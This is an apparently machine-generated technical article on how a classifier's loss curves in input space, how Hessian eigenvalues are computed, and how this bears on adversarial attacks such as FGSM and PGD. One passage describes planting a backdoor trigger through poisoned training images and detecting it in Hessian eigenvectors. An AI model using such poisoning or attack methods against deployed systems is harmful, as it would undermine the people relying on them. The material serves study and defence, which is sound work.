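# How a neural network's loss curves in different input directions, and what this means for adversarial attacks

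## Slope, curvature and attacks on the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network get it wrong. In the usual case, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly, an attacker shifts each pixel by a few shades, too little for most people to notice, and the classifier then gives it a different label. Random changes of the same size rarely do this. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, describes ordinary networks that withstand random noise of very large variance but fail under a tiny perturbation in the right direction.

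The direction of a change to the input matters a great deal. Researchers usually study its effect through the network's loss, a number that training reduces and that is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. Around a typical image, the loss rises quickly in a few directions and barely changes in most others. This unevenness is called anisotropy. The term can refer to slope or curvature, and papers often don't distinguish between the two.

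### The loss as a function of the input

Training varies a network's weights, but to study attacks we hold the weights and the true label fixed and vary the image. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The network turns x into one score per class (a logit), the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is ℓ(x) = −log p, where p is the probability of the true class. With two classes, the network misclassifies the image when p is below one half, or equivalently when the loss is above log 2, about 0.69. With more classes, no single loss threshold separates correct answers from errors. A loss below log 2 still guarantees a correct answer, but an image with a higher loss may also be classified correctly if the remaining probability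 is split among the wrong classes.

The gradient g = ∇ℓ(x) is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one per input value. The slope, or first derivative, in a direction u of length 1 is gᵀu, and a direction is steep if its slope is large. The slope is largest along g and zero in every direction perpendicular to g, so it depends only on the component of u along g.

The input Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives ∂²ℓ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. The second derivative of the loss in direction u is uᵀHu, and a direction is curved if this number is large, meaning that the slope changes quickly along it. An eigenvector v of H satisfies Hv = λv, and its eigenvalue λ is the second derivative in that direction. The eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to one another. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has more than nine million entries, and in practice researchers compute its largest eigenvalues from products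 of H with chosen vectors, without writing out the matrix. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, call the sorted list of eigenvalues the curvature profile. The few eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value span the high-curvature subspace. Unlike slope, curvature can be large in several independent directions at the same point.

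For any other direction, the second derivative is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and its expected value for a random direction is their plain mean. If one eigenvalue is 20 and the other 3,071 are zero, a random direction has an expected second derivative of about 0.0065. To explain why networks tolerate random noise, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that most of the eigenvalues they show are near zero, and that random noise usually has only a small component along the directions of the others.

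Slope and curvature together give the second-order Taylor approximation of the loss after a small perturbation r:

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

The gradient changes too, from g to roughly g + Hr.

Below, "curvature" means the second derivative itself, as it does in most work on attacks. In geometry, curvature describes how a surface bends, which depends on the slope as well as the second derivative. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) therefore divides each eigenvalue by √(1 + ‖gradient‖²). With a gradient of length 10, an eigenvalue of 20 becomes a geometric curvature of about 2.

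### Equal slopes, unequal distances

In an example with two input coordinates, the loss has gradient g = (0.2, 0.2) and Hessian H = diag(20, 0), and the network errs once the loss has risen by 0.5. With two classes, this fits an image whose true class starts at a probability of about 0.82. The slope is 0.2 along both axes, but the second derivative is 20 along the first and zero along the second.

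A step of length a along the second axis raises the loss by 0.2a, so the increase reaches the 0.5 needed for an error at a = 2.5. Along the first axis, the initial slope is the same, but the loss rises by 0.2a + 10a². This increase reaches 0.5 at a ≈ 0.21, less than a tenth of the distance, with the curvature term contributing about 0.46. A step in the opposite direction along the first axis initially lowers the loss, but still reaches an error at a ≈ 0.23.

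In the curved direction, slope and curvature contribute equally to the change in loss at a distance of a = 0.02. The slope dominates at shorter distances and the curvature at longer ones.

The distinction between slope and curvature helps resolve an apparent contradiction in the older literature. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) blamed the vulnerability of networks on their being too linear. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that linearity helps. They drew a one-dimensional picture, much like the example above, in which several loss curves share a value and a slope at x but cross the error threshold sooner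 the more they curve. The two arguments can both be right, because the first is about a large total slope, which requires no curvature, and the second is about the effect of adding curvature while the slope stays fixed.

### The curvature of the loss and the curvature of the boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes receive equal scores. The loss is an unreliable guide to the boundary's shape. For example, a linear classifier for two classes, with score wᵀx + b, has a flat boundary, but its cross-entropy loss has the Hessian p(1 − p)wwᵀ, with one positive eigenvalue, p(1 − p)‖w‖², in the direction of w.

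Slope can mislead in the same way. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a positive constant changes the loss without changing any decision or moving the decision boundary. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Its logits were so large that the computed gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, so a gradient-based attack made no progress. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack on this equivalent classifier gave a much more accurate, and lower, estimate of its robustness.

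Some papers still use the loss's curvature to estimate the boundary's curvature. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) estimates how sharply the boundary bends from the largest eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian, because calculating it directly takes a lot of computation. For the linear classifier above, that estimate would be positive even though the boundary is flat. The estimate may still track the boundary's curvature in deep networks, but that needs separate evidence. A curved boundary is not necessarily easier to attack either, because what matters is the distance from the image to the boundary, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out. They do see a correlation in neural networks between the directions in which the loss curves and the directions in which attacks succeed, but this is an empirical observation and does not follow from the definitions.

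### Flatness with respect to the weights

"Flat minima" and "loss landscape" usually refer to the loss as a function of the weights, with the data held fixed. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, ask whether the loss on adversarial examples changes much when the weights are perturbed. Robustness papers differ in which Hessian they use. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses the Hessian with respect to the weights, while *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a study of poisoned training data, uses the Hessian with respect to the input.

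The loss surfaces over weights and over inputs are related. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) cites earlier findings that adversarially robust networks tend to have lower curvature in weight space, and that training methods which seek flat minima improve robustness as a side effect. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) derive robustness close to an input from flatness, but find that it does not extend further out. They also report that adversarial examples often lie in large flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

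*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that the certificate from Walter and colleagues can fail even close to the input, because it ignores the slope of the loss. The certificate is a formula meant to give a radius within which the loss cannot rise by more than a set amount. It keeps curvature terms but drops the slope, on the ground that the network sits at a minimum of its training loss. At such a minimum the average gradient over the training examples is zero, but individual examples can have large gradients that cancel out. Opazo's counterexample has three training points at x = 1, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0, so the best classifier gives label 1 a probability of two thirds. Moving an input with label 1 from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the 0.000011 that the formula allows.

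The effect also appears in trained networks. Opazo perturbed the features just before the last layer of five CIFAR-10 networks, using 2,048 test images. When the perturbation was one thousandth as long as the feature vector, the missing slope term was typically 10.6 times the curvature term. When it was one hundredth as long, the two terms were about equal. The two-coordinate example shows the same crossover. However, the curvature term here is an upper bound computed from the last layer's weights, not a measured second derivative.

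A second reason to keep the surfaces apart is that different weights can compute the same function. *The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) notes that switching between such weights can make the function look arbitrarily flat or sharp. Opazo gives a simple case in which adding the same vector to every row of the last layer's weight matrix shifts all logits equally, so no probability changes. The flatness measure behind the certificate can still grow without limit. The gradient and Hessian with respect to the input stay the same because ℓ(x) is unchanged.

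### Budgets, access and scores

An attacker who can change an image without limit can always succeed, so every test sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, while an ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each coordinate and lets all of them change at once. The values of ε for the two kinds of budget are therefore not directly comparable. For example, a common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-step colour scale, and a perturbation that changes all 3,072 coordinates by this amount has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

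*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes white-box access as full knowledge of the network's architecture and parameter values, which an attacker needs to compute gradients. A black-box attacker has only limited access, for example to the network's outputs. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence as well as the weights and designs the attack to counter that defence, including any step that alters the image before classification.

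Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Attack success is the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors. A network with 95% ordinary accuracy and an attack success of 60% therefore has a robust accuracy of 38%. Both figures depend on the attack as well as the network. Real attacks miss some of the errors that exist within the budget, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. The same network can measure 38% under one attack and 0.2% under another, as in an example below.

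### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) ignores curvature. If the loss were linear, the best perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget would move every coordinate as far as the budget allows in the direction that raises the loss, which is given by the sign of the gradient. The method is exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 (pixel values run from 0 to 1) raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

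Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. For an ℓ∞ budget the rule is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ℓ(xₜ)) )

where α is the step size and Π returns the result to the allowed set around the original image. (The attack climbs the loss; the "descent" is on its negative.) Under an ℓ∞ budget, Π clips each coordinate that has strayed more than ε from its original value. For ℓ2 the step follows the gradient scaled to length α, and Π shortens a perturbation that has become longer than ε. Attackers usually begin at a random point within the budget and restart several times. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives a typical current setting: 20 steps of α = 0.25ε and three restarts, with the worst result counted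 for each image.

In the two-coordinate example, extra steps let an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 raise the loss by more than the 0.5 needed. A single step of length 0.25 along the gradient goes diagonally and raises the loss by only 0.38. Three PGD steps of length 0.1 from the original point, with the last one pulled back to the budget, end at about (0.24, 0.08) and raise it by 0.63, because the recomputed gradient points more towards the curved axis.

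Real networks show a similar gap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Its robust accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After further training on adversarial examples, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. They attribute the narrow gap to the lower curvature of the retrained network, whose gradient changes little from step to step, so that one step works nearly as well as twenty.

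Four other attacks recur in the literature:

- BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, is the same repeated, clipped step, begun at the original image.
- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, has no fixed budget; it repeatedly approximates the boundary by a flat one and takes the shortest step to it.
- APGD, by Croce and Hein, is PGD with momentum and a step size that halves when progress stalls.
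- AutoAttack, also theirs, combines two versions of APGD with two attacks of a different kind, and in their tests on over 50 published models it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases.

### Two meanings of "projection"

The Π in PGD projects a perturbation onto the budget, leaving it unchanged if it is small enough and trimming it otherwise. "Projection" can also refer to a defence or experiment that deletes every component lying in a chosen subspace. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, this operation replaces a perturbation r with r − VVᵀr, however small r is. Calling it "subspace removal" helps avoid confusion. Removing the curved axis from the PGD result above turns (0.24, 0.08) into (0, 0.08) and reduces the rise in the loss from 0.63 to less than 0.02.

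## Computing the curvature of the loss in many input directions

In the two-coordinate example, the Hessian had only four entries, so it was easy to see which axis was curved and remove it. For a real classifier, researchers have to find the curved directions first. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. At the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels, each Hessian would have about 22.7 billion entries and take up 90 gigabytes of memory. Researchers therefore work only with products Hv of the Hessian H and a vector v.

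### Hessian-vector products

Automatic differentiation, the technique that software uses to compute a network's gradients, can also compute such a product exactly:

1. Compute the gradient g = ∇ℓ(x) and keep a record of the operations that led to it.
2. Take the dot product gᵀv with a fixed vector v, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate this number with respect to x. The result is Hv.

Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, credit the method to Pearlmutter (1994) and say it takes on the same order of computation as an ordinary gradient. For a direction u of length 1, a single product Hu is enough to compute the second derivative uᵀ(Hu).

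The alternative is a finite difference, which needs only two ordinary gradients, one at the image and one a short step away:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

The direction z has length 1, and h is the step length. To compute a central difference, we subtract the gradient at x − hz from the gradient at x + hz and divide by 2h. On a smooth loss, the error shrinks with h² instead of h.

### From products to eigenvectors

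Power iteration starts from a random vector v and repeatedly replaces it with Hv/‖Hv‖. Each multiplication by H scales v's component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue in absolute value comes to dominate, and vᵀHv converges to that eigenvalue. Convergence is slower when the second-largest eigenvalue is closer in absolute value to the largest. If it is half as large, the second component halves relative to the first with each multiplication, but if it is nine tenths as large, a tenfold reduction takes 22 multiplications. To find the next eigenvector, one repeats the procedure while subtracting the components along those already found.

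The Lanczos algorithm gets more information from the same products because it keeps all of them. It multiplies a random starting vector by H, subtracts the components along the two most recent vectors, rescales the remainder to length 1 and multiplies again. After m products it has m perpendicular vectors. Restricted to their span, H becomes an m × m matrix with non-zero entries only on and next to the diagonal, and the eigenvalues of this small matrix approximate those of H. The approximations to the largest and smallest eigenvalues become accurate first, so the method suits a search for the most positive and most negative curvature. Rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, and copies of eigenvalues already found then appear as new ones. Making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones prevents this but takes some extra computation.

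For images as small as CIFAR-10's, one can compute the full curvature profile. Taking z along each of the 3,072 coordinate axes gives the columns of H one at a time, and a standard routine then finds all the eigenvalues. With finite differences, this takes 3,073 gradients per image, or about 307,000 for 100 images. Each column comes from a different short segment, so the resulting matrix is not exactly symmetric, and one has to average it with its transpose before finding the eigenvalues.

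### What the step length decides

As long as the gradient has no jumps, the finite difference equals the average of the exact product Hz along the segment from x to x + hz, so h sets the distance over which it measures curvature. On a smooth loss, a very short step gives Hz at the image itself, until the two gradients are so similar that rounding error dominates their difference.

Many image classifiers are not smooth in this sense because they use the ReLU function, max(0, a), which is linear on either side of a kink at zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and every logit is a linear function of the image within each region. The gradient of a logit is constant inside a region and jumps at the border. Automatic differentiation works at a single point, so it misses these jumps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues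 point out that the Hessian it computes for the logits is exactly zero. They chose a finite h to measure how the gradient varies across the neighbourhood in which an attacker moves.

Suppose that, along some direction, the slope of the loss rises by 0.2 at a kink every 0.01 units and is constant in between. Automatic differentiation gives a second derivative of 0. A finite difference of the slope with step h = 0.005 gives 0 or 40, depending on whether the step crosses a kink. A step of 0.1 crosses ten kinks and gives 2/0.1 = 20, and a step of 0.5 crosses fifty and also gives 20. Over distances like these, the loss rises like 10a², the same parabola as along the curved axis in the two-coordinate example. For an attacker with a budget of 0.25, the relevant curvature is therefore 20, regardless of the exact Hessian at the image.

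A long step can also give a misleading estimate of the curvature. If the slope jumps by 2 close to the image and is otherwise constant, the finite difference is 20 at h = 0.1 but only 2 at h = 1. The sensible step is about as long as the perturbations under study.

Comparing results across papers also requires knowing the pixel scale. Changing the range of pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every eigenvalue by 255², or about 65,000, although the network and its decisions stay the same. The effect of a given h also depends on the scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give h = 1.5 for a training penalty built from this finite difference. Their pixel values run from 0 to 255, and their z has length 1 and changes every colour value equally, so the step moves each value by 0.03 of a shade. With pixels from 0 to 1, the same h would move each value by about 7 shades, close to the common attack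 budget of 8. They give no h for their curvature profiles.

### Why so few directions curve

For a piecewise-linear network, the exact Hessian has a simple formula. Let J be the Jacobian of the logits, a matrix whose row k is the gradient of logit k with respect to the image. Let p be the vector of class probabilities and y the vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The chain rule gives the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as g = Jᵀ(p − y). Differentiating once more gives two terms, one from the change in p and one from the change in J:

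H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)∇²sₖ

where sₖ is logit k and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. In a piecewise-linear network ∇²sₖ is zero everywhere except on the borders between regions, so only the first term remains:

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derives this formula and proves that H has no negative eigenvalues. For any direction u, the entries of Ju are the slopes of the logits along u, and uᵀHu is the variance of these slopes, with each class weighted by its probability. A variance cannot be negative, so neither can the eigenvalues of H. The variance is zero if all the logits change at the same rate. The true label affects the gradient but does not appear in the formula for the Hessian.

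The formula limits the number of independent input directions in which the loss can curve. Row k of diag(p) − ppᵀ sums to pₖ − pₖ = 0, so the matrix sends the vector of all ones to zero, and its rank is at most K − 1 for K classes. Multiplying by J on either side cannot raise the rank. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, at most nine of H's 3,072 eigenvalues are non-zero. Singla and colleagues credit Yao and colleagues (2018) with an earlier bound of K.

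At this scale, the curvature of a ReLU network's loss is therefore strongly anisotropic by construction, even when the weights are random and untrained. Automatic differentiation finds only a handful of curved directions in such a network because there are few classes, so their number is not evidence about training or vulnerability. The size of the non-zero eigenvalues can be informative, as can the curvature that appears only at a finite h.

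The formula also reduces the computation needed for the exact profile. The non-zero eigenvalues of H are those of a K × K matrix, so computing them on CIFAR-10 takes ten gradients, one per logit, instead of 3,072 Hessian-vector products. Singla and colleagues used a similar shortcut to decompose the Hessian of ResNet-50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, in about 4.2 seconds on one graphics card.

They also proved that a single direction dominates when the network is confident and there are many classes. Suppose the predicted class has probability 1 − (K − 1)ε and each of the others has ε. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ then has K − 2 eigenvalues equal to ε and one that is larger by a factor of K times the top probability. At 99% confidence, this factor is 9.9 for ten classes and 990 for a thousand. If the prediction is correct, the large eigenvalue's eigenvector is parallel to p − y. Multiplying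 p − y by Jᵀ gives the gradient of the loss, so the loss curves most in nearly the same direction as it rises fastest.

Singla and colleagues checked a consequence of this on 1,000 ImageNet images by computing maps of which pixels mattered to the loss, with and without the Hessian term. The maps were similar where ResNet-50 was confident and could differ considerably where it wasn't. The proof assumes that the wrong classes share the leftover probability equally, which doesn't fit a photograph that could be either of two dog breeds.

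### The Fisher information matrix

The matrix Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J also has a name in statistics. The Fisher information matrix with respect to the input is

F(x) = Σₖ pₖ (∇log pₖ)(∇log pₖ)ᵀ

and substituting ∇log pₖ = Jᵀ(eₖ − p), where eₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, gives the same expression. The two matrices are equal in a piecewise-linear network. In a smooth network, F is only the first of the two terms in H.

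Fisher information is usually computed with respect to a model's parameters. In *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022) instead compute the Fisher information matrix F with respect to the input. They show that if a small input perturbation v changes the network's predicted probabilities from p to q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is approximately ½vᵀFv. The top eigenvector of F is therefore the direction in which a tiny step changes the predicted probabilities most.

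Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose the largest eigenvalue of F as a measure of robustness that can be computed without running an attack. Their upper bound on this eigenvalue, the largest pₖ(1 − pₖ) times the squared norm of J, is too small by a factor of two. When two classes each have probability 0.5 and J is the identity matrix, the bound is 0.25 but the eigenvalue is 0.5. The paper's bound for the softmax function includes the missing factor.

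### Confident networks look flat

With two classes, let s be the difference between the two logits and p the probability of the true class. The Hessian of a piecewise-linear network then takes the same form as a linear classifier's:

H = p(1 − p) ∇s ∇sᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. The curvature therefore almost vanishes when the softmax saturates with p near 1, even when the logits change sharply with the image.

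A linear classifier shows why this can mislead. If an image lies on the correct side of the boundary, at a distance of 0.5, and s is c times the distance, then changing c rescales the logits without changing any decision.

| Multiplier c | Probability of the true class | p(1 − p) | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 0.66 |
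| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.018 |

The second derivative rises and then falls sharply, but the attacker needs a perturbation of 0.5 in every row. Someone who compared only the second and last rows might wrongly conclude that the last classifier was far more robust.

Flatness with respect to the weights has the same problem. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) shows that the gradient and Hessian over the weights both tend to zero as the cross-entropy loss does, so measures of sharpness shrink simply because the network fits its training data well.

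Saturation probably also affects the figures of Zhang and colleagues. For VGG16, an older convolutional network, they report a mean largest eigenvalue of 0.09 on CIFAR-10. They also report that the mean reciprocal of these eigenvalues is 97,686. It would be about 11 if every image had an eigenvalue near 0.09. At least one image must therefore have an eigenvalue below 0.00002. A very confident prediction is the obvious explanation, though we cannot confirm this from the averages.

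A longer step helps. In the last row of the table, a finite difference with h = 0.5 towards the boundary gives about 20 instead of 0.018, because the second gradient comes from a point where the softmax is no longer saturated. Another option is to leave out the softmax. Mustafa and colleagues use the Hessian H of the difference between two logits, and search for the most curved direction v with ten steps of gradient ascent on the length of Hv. But that Hessian is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so their theorem assumes twice-differentiable scores. A third option is to compare networks only on images that they classify with similar confidence.

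### Summarising a profile

A list of 3,072 eigenvalues needs some summary. Three measures of how unevenly the curvature is spread are useful, where d is the number of input values:

- The *largest-to-mean ratio* divides the largest |λᵢ| by the average of all |λᵢ|. When no eigenvalue is negative, it compares the most curved direction with the expected value for a random one.
- The *top-k share* is the part of Σλᵢ² that comes from the k largest eigenvalues in absolute value.
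- The *participation ratio*, (Σ|λᵢ|)² / Σλᵢ², estimates how many directions carry the curvature. It is m if m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and d if all are equal.

A researcher can estimate the sums without computing the full profile. If the entries of z are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, zᵀHz has mean Σλᵢ and ‖Hz‖² has mean Σλᵢ². Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the second sum with 100 such vectors per image. Each vector has a length of about 55 on CIFAR-10, so with the same h it moves the image about 55 times as far as a unit vector does.

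If the Hessian H has nine eigenvalues of 10 and 3,063 of zero, the loss has a second derivative of 10 in its most curved directions. In a random direction, the expected second derivative is 90/3,072, or about 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The largest among 1,000 random directions is typically only about 0.09. Power iteration finds a direction with a second derivative of 10 after one Hessian-vector product, because multiplying a random vector by H removes every component outside the nine-dimensional high-curvature subspace.

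When eigenvalues are equal, only the span of their eigenvectors is well defined, so the direction power iteration finds in that subspace depends on the random starting vector. In exact arithmetic, the Lanczos algorithm would stop after two matrix-vector products and return the eigenvalues 10 and 0, without showing that 10 occurs nine times. Versions that start from several vectors at once can avoid this.

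Results from Zhang and colleagues show the weakness of random directions in practice. For ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, their gradient-based method gave a mean largest eigenvalue of 0.73. Their black-box method, which takes the largest value over random directions, gave 0.0032, which is 228 times smaller. On medical images, the two methods gave 5.95 and 0.0056. They conclude that the methods still rank the datasets in the same order. This is true of these two datasets, but the black-box method plainly does not estimate the largest eigenvalue.

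The three measures can give conflicting results. In the table below, the first two profiles have the same mean, and the third adds a small background curvature to the first.

| Eigenvalues | Mean | Largest-to-mean ratio | Top-1 share | Top-9 share | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of 10, rest 0 | 0.029 | 341 | 11% | 100% | 9 |
| 50, 20, 10, 5, 2, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, rest 0 | 0.029 | 1,707 | 82% | 100% | 2.7 |
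| Nine of 10, rest 0.03 | 0.059 | 169 | 11% | 99.7% | 37 |

The average curvature over random directions does not distinguish the first two profiles, although one has a single dominant direction and the other has nine. In the third profile, 3,063 tiny eigenvalues quadruple the participation ratio but barely change the top-9 share, because the share uses squared eigenvalues and the squares of the tiny ones are negligible. The share is therefore the safer measure when a finite difference adds noise to every eigenvalue. None of the three measures changes if all the eigenvalues shrink by the same factor, so a paper should also report the largest eigenvalue.

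### Profiles of trained image classifiers

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the best-known full profiles. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, used finite differences to compute all 3,072 eigenvalues at each of 100 random test images, and averaged the sorted lists. They then fine-tuned the network for 20 passes over adversarial examples made with DeepFool and measured again. In the original network, a few eigenvalues are large and most are close to zero. Fine-tuning greatly reduces the large ones, and the same happens on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

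The small number of large eigenvalues is weaker evidence than it appears, since the softmax term alone would produce up to nine. The drop after fine-tuning is better evidence because the architecture, data and pixel scale stay the same. Saturation could cause such a drop if fine-tuning made the network much more confident, but adversarial training usually makes networks less confident. The published profiles are plots, so they support a claim of a large decrease better than an exact ratio. Averaging also hides whether a few images account for most of the curvature and whether the loss curves in the same directions for different images.

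*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) studies directions of high curvature that are shared across images. Granziol planted a trigger, a small L-shaped mark, in CIFAR images and gave the marked images a wrong label, so that the trained network would assign that label to any image with the mark. He looked for the mark in the input Hessian of a 110-layer residual network. He computed Hessian-vector products by automatic differentiation, averaged them over the whole dataset, and ran ten Lanczos iterations to get the top eigenvectors.

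With enough poisoned images, the trigger became visible in these eigenvectors, although not always in the first. In one CIFAR-10 series, the first eigenvector matched the trigger best when 1% or 3% of images carried it, with an overlap of 0.50 in both cases (1 would be a perfect match). At 2%, the second eigenvector matched best, with an overlap of 0.38, so power iteration stopped after one eigenvector would have missed it.

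Unlike a profile at one image, the averaged Hessian gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves at many images. Its rank can be far above nine, because each image contributes its own nine directions. Images classified with low confidence also dominate the average. With two classes and equally steep logits, an image at p = 0.5 contributes 250 times as much as one at p = 0.999.

The study also found that the trigger could control a poisoned network's predictions before it appeared in the top eigenvector. Granziol explains the lag with a simpler model, kernel regression, in which each training example adds a positive or negative bump to the score around itself. The poisoned examples create a large spike in the input curvature if the triggered test image lies on the slope of their bump. Near the top of the bump, their effect on the score is greatest, but the gradient of the score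 is close to zero, so the part of the curvature that depends on the gradient nearly vanishes. The poison can therefore strongly affect an image even when the input curvature there is low.

### Transformers and language models

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full curvature profile of a large transformer over its inputs. The closest measurement is by Zhang and colleagues, who included ViT-B/16, an image transformer, in their comparison on CIFAR-10. Its mean largest Fisher eigenvalue was 0.61, compared with 0.77 and 2.18 for the convolutional networks ResNet18 and DenseNet121. Yet both attacks they tried succeeded more often on the transformer than on ResNet18 (97.0% versus 89.2% for PGD). The comparison also omits part of the transformer's curvature. Attention is a smooth, nonlinear function of the image, so the second term of the Hessian does not vanish, and F no longer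 equals H.

Other recent work on transformers measures curvature over the weights. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) calculates the Hessian of a transformer block and finds that the largest entries belong to the value matrices, one of the sets of weights in the attention mechanism. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) uses Hessian-vector products and power iteration on image transformers. These methods would work for the input with few changes, but the curvature values in both papers apply only to the weights.

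Text consists of discrete tokens, so for a language model one would have to differentiate with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. The limit on rank is also weaker, because the classes are all the possible next tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the softmax term can have rank up to 99,999. For a prompt of 100 tokens with 4,096 values each, at least three quarters of the directions are still flat in this term. The embedding of a single token has only 4,096 dimensions, so the limit doesn't restrict the rank.

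*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, October 2026) measures curvature inside language models by differentiating a loss twice with respect to a vector added to the hidden activations, the intermediate values between layers. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it reports condition numbers (the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, in absolute value) from 50 to 3,727. The computation used central differences with a step of 0.01 and 40 Lanczos iterations, which are too few to resolve the smallest of some 4,000 eigenvalues, so the exact ratios depend on when the algorithm stops. An attacker who controls only the input may be unable to move the activations in the directions measured.

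## Measuring the curvature of the decision boundary

Rescaling a network's logits can flatten the loss without moving the decision boundary, so some researchers measure the shape of the boundary instead. This shape is also more directly relevant to attacks, which succeed when they move an image across the boundary.

### From a boundary point to principal curvatures

For an image x of class i, the procedure has four steps:

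1. Use an attack such as DeepFool to find the smallest perturbation r that takes the image to the boundary. At z = x + r, class i ties with some other class j.
2. Take the difference between the two logits, F = fᵢ − fⱼ, which is positive on the image's side and zero on the boundary. Compute its gradient ∇F and Hessian H_F at z.
3. Scale the gradient to length 1 to get the normal n, which is perpendicular to the boundary. The matrix P = I − nnᵀ deletes the component along n and keeps the tangent directions, those that run along the boundary.
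4. Project the Hessian, divide by the length of the gradient and change the sign: S = −P H_F P / ‖∇F‖.

The eigenvalues of S are the principal curvatures, and its eigenvectors are the principal directions. The normal always has eigenvalue zero and doesn't count, which leaves 3,071 principal curvatures for a CIFAR-10 image.

The matrix S represents the shape operator, which *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) defines as the negative of the change in the unit normal as one moves along the surface. A small step v along the boundary changes the gradient by H_F v. The part of this change along n only changes the gradient's length, so P removes it. Dividing the rest by ‖∇F‖ gives how much the normal turns.

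The result does not depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying F by five multiplies both the Hessian and the gradient by five, and the factor cancels. Passing F through a smooth increasing function that maps zero to zero, such as a saturating one, also leaves the result unchanged. Apart from a shared scale factor, which cancels as before, this only adds a multiple of nnᵀ to the Hessian, and P removes that term.

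Measured curvature depends on the pixel scale, because curvature has units of one over length. Changing the pixel range from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every principal curvature by 255. The product of a curvature and the distance from the image to the boundary is the same on either scale.

### Checking the sign on a circle

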